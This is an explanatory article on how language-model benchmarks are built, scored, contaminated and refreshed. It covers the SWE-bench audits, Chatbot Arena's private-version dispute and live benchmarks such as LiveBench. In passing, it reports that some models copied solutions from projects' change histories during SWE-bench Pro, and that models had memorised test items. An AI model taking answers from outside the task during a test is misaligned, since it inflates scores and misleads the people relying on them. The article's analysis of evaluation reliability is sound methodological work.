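# Dynamic and adaptive evaluation of language models: fresh test items, difficulty adjustment and the link between benchmark scores and real-world results

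## What does a benchmark score measure, and why does a fixed test become less informative?

Dynamic and adaptive evaluation test language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, with questions that vary. In a dynamic or refreshed test, the organisers replace questions over time, generate new ones, or draw them afresh from a private store. In an adaptive test, the model's answers so far determine the next question. Both methods respond to problems with the older fixed test, in which developers run every model on one unchanging list of questions and compare the percentage scores.

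### Items, benchmarks and harnesses

The smallest part of a test is an item, which is one question or task together with the method of scoring it. HumanEval, a Python programming test that OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 items. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) prints one of them in full. The task is to write a function that takes two positive integers and returns the even digits between them in ascending order. In the three examples provided, the function must return 2, 4, 6, 8 when given 2 and 8, the same list when given 8 and 2, and an empty list when given 10 and 14. The last example clarifies that "even digits" does not mean "even numbers", which would give 10, 12 and 14. The model writes the function, and a program runs it against unit tests, which call the function with chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. A function that fails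 any of these tests scores zero. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 unit tests per item, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced it.

A common mathematics test uses problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. The 2026 edition has 30 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. An invented problem in the same style is to find the last three digits of 7^2026. The answer is 649, because the last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps, so 7^2026 ends in the same three digits as 7^6, which is 117,649.

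Evaluators have to make choices even when scoring looks trivial, as it does here. MathArena, a platform that runs models on recent competitions, tells the model to put its final answer in a box, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). The scoring program in *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reads only the last answer a model states, even if that answer is malformed. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) averages eight attempts per problem and marks an attempt wrong if the model runs out of space before finishing. These differences make the same 30 problems a slightly different test in each case.

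A benchmark is a set of items with fixed rules for running and scoring models on them. Its score is usually the percentage of items that the model gets right. During the test, the model runs inside a harness, which consists of the software, tools, prompts and limits that surround it. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks in real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's product, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

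Later measurements make the harness look less important. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on the same 642 tasks. The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that, on one set of hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and running the same harness a second time changed just as many. The earlier and later findings are probably both right for the cases they cover. Some large gaps arise because a harness is badly connected to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites one that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Differences between well-connected harnesses seem to be small on average, but they can still favour one model over another, so a score reflects both the model and the harness.

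### How much of a score is luck?

Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 items right, a score of 80%. (SWE-bench Verified, a much-used coding benchmark, has 500 items.) A different 500 items of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a large imaginary population of possible items, which gives the standard error, the typical size of the accident:

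√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

For a score of 80% with a standard error of 1.8 points, the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. If a second model gets a similar score on a separate test of the same size, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points, so a gap is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is about 5 points or more. On 30 AIME problems, the standard error at 80% is over 7 points, and each problem is worth 3.3 points.

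The simple formula for the standard error assumes that the items are independent. MGSM, a multilingual arithmetic test, has 2,500 items, but they are translations of only 250 problems, and Miller found the true standard error to be almost twice what the formula gives. Generating a thousand new items from a handful of templates leads to the same kind of underestimate.

*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar items. The error that comes from the choice of items doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with a published question list. Most people who quote a benchmark score want to say something about the wider universe, so the error matters to them. Scores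 also vary because a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Running the whole test several times reveals only this second kind of variation, so a score that barely moves between runs can still depend a good deal on which items were chosen.

Giving two models the same items makes the comparison much sharper. Wang's illustration is a pair of exams: if one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's paper may simply have been easier, and that excuse disappears if both sat the same paper. The gain is easy to work out. Say model A gets 80% and model B gets 77% on the same 500 items, as follows:

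| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 370 | 30 |
| A wrong | 15 | 85 |

The two models were both right or both wrong on 455 of the 500 items, so only the other 45 give evidence about which is better. The leading model got 30 of those right and the other model got 15. The standard error of the item-by-item difference is √((45/500 − 0.03²)/500), or 1.3 points, so the 3-point lead is more than twice its standard error. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.6 points, and the lead could then easily be chance.

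Pairing helps more when the two models succeed and fail on the same items, as models tend to do in practice. If A alone had solved 80 items and B alone 65, their scores would not change, but the error would be 2.4 points, hardly an improvement. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, at scores near 50%, the smallest lead an evaluator could reliably detect is 11 points with separate scores, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Pairing requires no further test runs when the answers to each item are available. Yet *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

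### How a fixed test wears out

Adding more items of the same kind to a benchmark reduces sampling error, which is present from the day of release, but does not fix three other problems that grow with time.

Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. A model trained on an item may recall the answer instead of working it out. HumanEval's developers wrote its items by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many published problems. They then published the items on GitHub. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) counts rewordings as well as exact copies, but notes that researchers dispute this because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning once the wording has changed.

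Developers can tune a model to a test even if the test items never leak. They can keep whichever version of the model scores best, or train it on many tasks that resemble the items. Some of this is ordinary teaching, and a model drilled on powers of 7 does learn to find their last digits. But the score then rises faster than the broader ability people use it to measure.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnation when the top models bunch together well below that level, and a better generation of models may end it.

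The finding that 29 of 60 benchmarks exhibit saturation depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. The study divides the score gap between the first and fifth model by its standard error, calls the ratio R, and computes exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. But in the standard error it replaces the number of items with its square root, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. For 500 items with the first model at 92% and the fifth at 88%, this gives 0.82, which the study classes as high saturation. Using the actual number of items would give 0.01, which it classes as low. The ranking of benchmarks from more to less saturated changes little between the two methods (the rank correlation is 0.92), but fewer than one in five benchmarks stay in the same class.

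### The order of models and the level of their scores

A researcher choosing between two training methods needs to know which model is better, while a hospital or regulator needs to know whether a model is good enough. A benchmark score can support either conclusion without supporting the other. *Compass and certificate*, by the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, argues that most disputes about whether benchmarks "work" come from confusing the two. A benchmark used as a compass has to rank models correctly, while one used as a certificate of readiness has to give a score that is meaningful in itself. Koyejo connects this distinction with an older one in programme evaluation, between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while they build it, and summative evaluation, which judges the finished thing.

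Koyejo's best evidence that systems can keep their ranking when their scores change comes from image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a standard benchmark in that field, and ran existing systems on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking stayed almost the same. Koyejo takes this to show only that rankings can hold in this way. The new images were a new and somewhat harder sample from the same task, so the result does not extend to contamination, saturation or uneven tuning.

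Contamination that raised every model's score by six points would make the scores inaccurate without changing the ranking. But developers train on different data, so there is no reason to expect contamination to raise all scores equally. The same is true of tuning. Saturation mainly affects the ranking. If five models all score about 97%, the test cannot rank them, though the scores themselves may be quite informative. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a valid benchmark saturates, the task can be considered solved.

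The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A developer who follows a misleading score loses a training cycle, but when an unready system passes a bar, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement. A company can run a pilot before it commits, while a regulator often has to decide on standardised evidence, and developers have a strong incentive to optimise for whatever bar it sets. Koyejo thinks the field mostly does not yet know how to build a certificate for open-ended systems in real use.

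### Two kinds of validity

A benchmark may rank models reliably but still measure the wrong thing. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, the gaps between their headline scores were tiny. Nathan Lambert argues in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that these gaps were no help in deciding which model to use. People found the differences by working with the models.

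Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a test is meant to measure. That ability, such as "mathematical reasoning", is called the construct and cannot be observed directly. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), uses the example of GPQA, a test of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer such questions. It is weaker evidence of specialised scientific knowledge in general, because the test omits medicine, engineering and open-ended questions, and it is very little evidence of general reasoning. Bean and colleagues point out that a good AIME score does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers, because the test is written for students without calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic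 easy.

The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, describes evidence of predictive validity as showing how accurately test data from one time predict results on some other measure at a later time. For language models, the later measure might be users' preferences or the quality of finished work, and someone has to collect that data. A test can have one kind of validity without the other. Scores on a set of puzzles might predict which of several models office workers will like, merely because better-trained models tend to be better at everything. A careful test of programming skill might predict little about the quality of a company's software if that depends mostly on who reviews the code.

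### What each remedy can and cannot repair

Refreshing the items is the remedy for contamination. If 7^2026 is changed to 7^2027, the last three digits change from 649 to 543, so a model that had memorised 649 gets the new item wrong. A model drilled on that type of problem still gets it right, so new items of an old type do little about tuning. They don't help with saturation either, unless they are harder. Refreshing also means that models tested on different editions no longer share the same items, so evaluators lose the precision of paired comparison and any guarantee that 80% means the same in March and in September.

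Adaptive testing addresses saturation by matching the difficulty of items to a model's ability. An item that every leading model solves cannot distinguish between them, so an adaptive test selects items that the model may or may not solve. It relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that place item difficulty and language model ability on one scale. Adaptive testing needs fewer questions and can keep a large bank of items useful for longer. It does not protect against leaks of the bank, and a more precise estimate of ability does not correct a test that measures the wrong construct.

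Checking scores against real-world outcomes addresses validity, and it is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses whether a model is good enough for a given use. It does not fix a leaked or saturated test, though it may show that the test's scores no longer predict anything. It is also slow, and a newer model has often replaced the tested one by the time the outcomes are known. A score that predicted outcomes well last year may also stop doing so once developers start tuning models to raise it.

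## How much can leaked items and repeated tuning inflate a score?

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of a benchmark's items and gets all of them right, and that it solves a share p of the rest. Its score is then

c + (1 − c)p.

Suppose a model solves 60% of unseen items (p = 0.60), 20% of the test items have leaked (c = 0.20), and the model gets all the leaked items right. Its score is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68. A model that has seen none of the items and solves 64% of them is better but scores four points lower.

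The inflation is c(1 − p), which is 8 points in this example. Memory helps only with items that the model would otherwise get wrong, so the same leak would add only 1 point for a model that solves 95% of items unaided. Leaks therefore inflate scores most on hard tests. At p = 0.60, memorising just over 10% of the items is enough to overtake the 64% model.

The formula assumes that the memorised items are about as hard as the others. The leak would add nothing if the model would have solved all of them anyway, and the full 20 points if it would have failed them all. If memorisation is only partial, so that exposure raises the chance of a right answer from p to q, the inflation is c(q − p).

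### Rebuilding a familiar test

Outsiders rarely know c, but they can estimate the inflation by building a new test with the original method and comparing scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image-recognition benchmark, after researchers had tuned systems against both for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they took new photographs from the original source, Flickr, from a similar period, and paid crowd workers to repeat the original labelling task. The new test had 10,000 images, so sampling error could explain a difference of about one point. The accuracy of the best system on the old test fell from 82.9% there to 72.2% on the new one.

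Gains on the old test came with larger gains on the new one. They should have shrunk if years of tuning had mostly taught the systems the quirks of the old test. On CIFAR-10, a rise from 90% to 95% on the old test went with a rise from about 79% to 88% on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder, and supported this with a second experiment. They measured how often crowd workers picked each image as an example of its class, and built three versions of the ImageNet test that differed in this frequency, all using correctly labelled images from the same pool. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 12 points lower on the version with the least often picked images and 2 points higher on the version with the most often picked.

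Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained most of the ImageNet drop. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the new images to the old ones on picking frequency, but with only about ten workers per image, the measured frequencies were noisy. An image that reached the target frequency had often been measured too high and was harder than it looked. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

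This is reassuring about tuning, but less so about leaks. If every system had memorised the same share c of the test items, its true ability would be (score − c)/(1 − c), which is also a straight line with a slope above 1 and also keeps the systems in the same order. The image systems had mostly learned from one fixed set of training images, whereas c probably differs between language models, so the stable ranking of the image systems is a poor guide to language models.

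Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, created a new version of GSM8k, a set of word problems that OpenAI published in 2021 to test language models. People wrote the 1,205 problems in the new version, GSM1k, without help from a language model, aiming for the same number of solution steps as in GSM8k. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers disagreed. The team also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

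The two tests seem to be equally hard. People who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have been trained on GSM8k, did about equally well on both tests.

The worst of the newer models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.6, so memorisation is probably part of the cause. But much of these models' ability did not come from memorisation. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems. By the formula, a 6-point drop at p = 0.5 corresponds to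 memorising 12% of the items.

The leading models of 2024 showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues think strong models had learned to do the arithmetic, whether or not they had seen the test. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. This is plausible, but the experiment also had little power to detect leaks in such models, because the top scores on GSM8k were above 95%, and at that level memorising a fifth of the test adds about one point.

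### Why text searches miss paraphrased leaks

Writing a new test is expensive, so developers mostly try to remove leaked items before training. The usual method is to cut each test item into overlapping runs of, say, eight words or word fragments, known as n-grams, and delete any training document that contains one of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a careful version that gives rare runs more weight than common ones. The search found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the training data. The report notes that this search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

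The problem about the last three digits of 7^2026 shows why. A web page might contain the same problem, reworded to ask for the remainder when 7^2026 is divided by 1,000. The answer is still 649, but the two versions share no run of eight words. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on a large collection of translated training text, warns that translated items can go undetected in the same way and still raise scores.

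Leaked test items can inflate scores by a large amount. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on reworded test items matched GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, GSM8k and MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Text searches for leaked items can wrongly flag a question, because two different multiple-choice questions may offer the same options.

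Developers have been slow to adopt better ways of finding leaked test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveyed what developers of leading models disclose about cleaning their training data. The methods they named all compare wording, with run lengths from 10 to 20. Only the developers of Gemini 2.5 mentioned a search by meaning, and they gave no details. The same paper found training problems that contain a test item as a special case. For example, a model that has seen how to sort a list of any length has in effect seen the answer to an item about sorting five numbers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that a search for exact copies also misses fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions and synthetic data. A search strict enough to catch all of this would also delete a good deal of useful training text.

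People without access to the training data have to examine the model instead. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) groups detection methods by the access they require. White-box methods need the training data or the model's internals, gray-box methods need partial information such as the probabilities the model assigns to text, and black-box methods need only the model's answers.

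One gray-box method, which *Excess Separability* (2026) considers the most statistically careful, uses the order of the items. That order is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the benchmark file should not assign it a higher probability than any other order. An investigator can shuffle the items 99 times and compare the probability that the model assigns to each version. If the model never saw the file, there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the published order will score higher than all 99 shuffles. A positive result from a test like this is good evidence of exposure. But the method misses items that entered the training data one at a time or in different words, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the model has not seen them.

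### The two SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real software. Each item starts from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch passes if the changed code passes hidden tests from the original project. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of these items, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

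In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

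In 49 of the 82 items, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One item, from the code-checking tool Pylint, involved adding a feature to its diagrams, and the tests required a function named "get_annotation". The issue never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 26 items, the tests checked for behaviour not requested in the issue. An item from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

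OpenAI did not audit the 362 items that o3 solved reliably, so 82 is a minimum for the whole benchmark. If a model with no inside knowledge could pass none of the 82, it could score at most 83.6%. The leading models were already close to that.

Faulty items lowered the scores of models that followed the issue as written, while leaked items raised the scores of models that had been trained on the answers. Some items had both problems. The tests for an item from Django, a web framework, require a parameter named "edit_only" that the issue does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, so the model could supply it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Some of those solutions may have been good guesses, but 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, about as much as the best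 score had gained in half a year.

OpenAI then looked for memorised answers in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the details of each item, including the original fix, and had GPT-5 question each model over 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for some items. Gemini 3 Flash needed only an item's identification number. Because GPT-5 knew the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. The results show that all three developers' models had seen part of the benchmark. They do not include the share of items each model had memorised, so c is unknown and the formula cannot be used to calculate how many points the leaks were worth.

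OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder signs of memorization. On the 731 public items of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The recommendation lasted five months, according to Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the items were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 items. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a panel of five engineers per item judged 249 broken.

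Many of the faults were the same as before, but the engineers also found tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. They named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Such tests inflate scores without any leak. (Even a patch that passes thorough tests may be one that a project's maintainers would reject.)

The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 items. If the engineers were right that 249 items are broken, only 482 sound ones remain, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken items. Tests that check too little could account for about 69 of them. In the other cases, either the engineers were too quick to call an item broken, or the model guessed an unstated requirement, remembered it or found it somewhere. Some models did find solutions during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro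 because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Filtering the training data would not prevent this kind of leak, because the answer is available during the test itself.

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual items in either audit, so outsiders cannot recalculate scores using only the sound items. Developers also kept reporting results they knew to be doubtful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement in April 2026 included a SWE-bench Pro score with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

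### Inflation without a leak

A developer can also inflate a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, as it would for a model scoring 80% on 500 items. If the scores were independent, the best of the ten would on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or 2.8 points. In practice, related versions fail many of the same items, so their scores share much of their random error. If the correlation between scores is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, it would be 1.4 points.

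Developers who use each score to design the next submission can inflate their scores much more than this. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions in which entrants submit yes-or-no answers and see how many are right. The attacker submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. With 4,000 hidden answers, a typical surviving set scores only 50.6%, but after 1,000 submissions, a vote among the 500 or so survivors would score about 61%. The attacker has learned nothing about the task, so the same procedure would score 50% on new items. The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items.

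Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, gives entrants less information. The organisers choose a margin, for example one point. If a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it shows the previous best. An entrant whose best is 80% and whose next submission scores 80.6% still sees 80%, and cannot tell whether the new version was slightly better or much worse. Most of the attacker's submissions therefore reveal almost nothing, and the displayed score can rise only a limited number of times.

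Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score then grows no faster than (log k/n)^(1/3). Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this bound by about a quarter but multiplies √(k/n) by about 32. Organisers who don't want to choose a margin can instead use the standard error of the item-by-item difference from the previous best, the paired comparison described earlier.

When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder mechanism to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, the ranking hardly changed because there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who care only about clear improvements on the previous best are in effect using the Ladder already. Recht and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why years of tuning did so little harm on ImageNet. But the mechanism requires an organiser who keeps the answers secret. If a benchmark is public, developers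 can score as many versions as they like on their own computers.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no answers to leak, and its questions are new every day. Visitors type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private versions of a model there and then published the rating of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's later conference version, the company made one of them public, and it ranked second on the leaderboard.

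To see how much a company could gain, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper also includes a simulation, but it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

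LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which is the difference between winning 50% and 51.6% of the time, and expected that gain to vanish as new votes arrived. It added that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped, and that any company could test privately if there was capacity. It also promised to mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

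The overlapping margins don't resolve the complaint, because two copies of one model can get different ratings purely by luck, and a company that can publish the higher rating benefits from that luck. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, similarly criticized the operators' first replies for not addressing the fact that companies could quietly withdraw their weaker results. But LMArena is right that gains from luck are temporary, because the votes after release are independent of the company's choice.

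A gain from choosing the version that Arena voters really prefer does not fade, and LMArena considers it a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. That is true only if Arena voters want roughly what other users want. Singh and colleagues have some evidence that a model can learn the preferences of Arena voters in particular. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge. The gain on the Arena itself may therefore differ in size, though some gain seems likely. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

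In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that after 27 private attempts, a lead must meet the same threshold as it would after 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the versions are. Outsiders know neither the number of versions nor their similarity, so Yang and Chen also calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been, at each level of similarity, before a published lead lost its statistical support. They applied this method to 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on fixed tests. Of these leads, 391 were too small to rule out chance even if there had been no hidden versions. One lead near the top loses its statistical support if the developer tried as few as three versions.

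## Do tests built from newly published material prevent leakage?

A model cannot have memorised a problem first published after its developer finished collecting training data. Several benchmarks therefore draw their items from sources that regularly produce dated material, such as programming contests, and test each model on items newer than its training cutoff. This prevents exact leaks as long as the dates are right and the model cannot look up the answers during the test. Comparing scores on items from before and after the cutoff works less well for detecting leaks, because scores can fall after the cutoff for other reasons and can stay level even when a model has seen the source of an item.

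### From a contest problem to a retired item

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version of the procedure. A program collects problems from three contest sites (LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces) and labels each with the date of its contest. It discards problems with images, and problems with several correct answers, which a simple comparison of outputs cannot score. It also leaves out the hardest problems, because almost no model could solve them in 2024.

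LiveCodeBench checks solutions to each problem against an average of about 17 test inputs with known correct outputs. It uses the contest site's own tests where it can get them. Otherwise, GPT-4 Turbo writes small programs that generate suitable inputs. Thousands of contestants have already tried the problems and found most of the unclear wording.

The 2024 collection had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. A model with a training cutoff at the end of August 2023 is tested only on the 349 that appeared from September onwards. If a developer does not publish a cutoff, the organisers use the model's release date. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator has to use problems newer than the later of the two cutoffs.

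This rule uses up items quickly. The collection grew by about 39 problems a month. Reducing the standard error to 3 points at a score of 50% requires 278 problems, so an evaluator would need about seven months of contests after the cutoff.

LiveCodeBench keeps its old problems and lets the evaluator choose a period, whereas *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2025) removes old questions. LiveBench has 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions, all with answers that a program can check. In one task, a program adds misspellings to a recent scientific abstract, and the model must correct them without changing anything else. The original abstract is the answer key.

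White and colleagues planned to replace a sixth of LiveBench's questions every month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and to keep new questions unpublished for a month. Dropping easy tasks makes the test harder, so scores from different editions can't be compared without adjustment. All models get the same questions, whatever their training cutoffs. The mathematics questions included reworded problems from AIME 2024, and the originals could have been in the training data of a model trained later that year. White and colleagues therefore describe LiveBench as "contamination-limited".

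The papers on these benchmarks describe planned updates more fully than completed ones. White and colleagues report two updates to LiveBench, one that added 90 questions and another that replaced 132, somewhat less than a sixth of the total. Steel.dev's undated guide, *General reasoning benchmark*, dates the latest LiveBench edition to 25 April 2025. If the guide was written much later, updates were not strictly monthly. The founding papers cover material up to May 2024 for LiveCodeBench and April 2025 for SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, so they cannot show whether updates stayed on schedule through 2026. It therefore helps to check the date of a test's newest items before interpreting a recent score.

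White and colleagues also found a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive editions of LiveBench. This is weak evidence that rankings stay stable when questions are replaced, because most of the questions stayed the same between editions.

### Software tasks need a working environment

A contest problem is a page of text, but a SWE-bench-style software task also needs the project's code from a specific date, installed with the right supporting packages so that its tests run. People used to set this up by hand. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWE-bench-Live, which automates the setup with a system called RepoLaunch.

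The organisers began with 8,577 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept 2,609 that were active enough and had a suitable licence. They then looked for issues that programmers had resolved with a change that also touched the project's tests. For each one, RepoLaunch works as follows:

1. A language model finds the files that explain how to install the project.
2. It chooses a base image, a ready-made system with the right version of Python.
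3. An agent (a model that can run commands) installs the project and tries to make its tests pass, reading the error messages as it goes.
4. A second agent runs the tests to check the result, and sends any failures back.
5. RepoLaunch saves the working environment so that every model starts from the same one.

Installation tools normally fetch the newest version of each package, which may not work with older code. RepoLaunch therefore limits them to versions that existed on the date of the code.

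The last check runs the project's tests before and after the programmers' original fix. At least one test must change from failing to passing, and the results must be the same over several runs. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) works on a larger scale. It filtered about 450,000 proposed code changes down to 21,336 tasks and selected 294 of them for the benchmark. A model reads the installation files, writes up to three installation recipes and corrects them using the error logs. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of projects.

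Running the original fix shows that a task has a solution, but not that its tests would accept a different correct one. Tests that reject correct solutions were the most common fault in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the human reviews behind that benchmark to spot faulty tasks. It judged whether the tests were sound with 67% accuracy, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. On whether the issue was clear, it scored 79%, below that baseline's 80%. Automatic collection can supply new tasks every month, but they probably have many of the same faults.

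### Two designs without a written answer key

Forecasting tests ask about events that have not happened yet, so no training data can contain the answers. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists ForecastBench among the benchmarks that build questions from current web data and update them weekly or monthly.

Suppose a model is asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates before 1 April, and it gives a probability of 70%. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and lower scores are better. The model scores 0.09 if the cut happens and 0.49 if it does not. If 70% is the true probability, its average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

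That advantage is small compared with the effect of luck on a single outcome. It takes about 84 independent questions of this kind for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error, and questions about the same election or the same bank are not independent. The results are also delayed until the outcomes are known. If a developer later tests a newer model on the old questions, its training data may include the outcomes, in which case the questions no longer prevent leakage.

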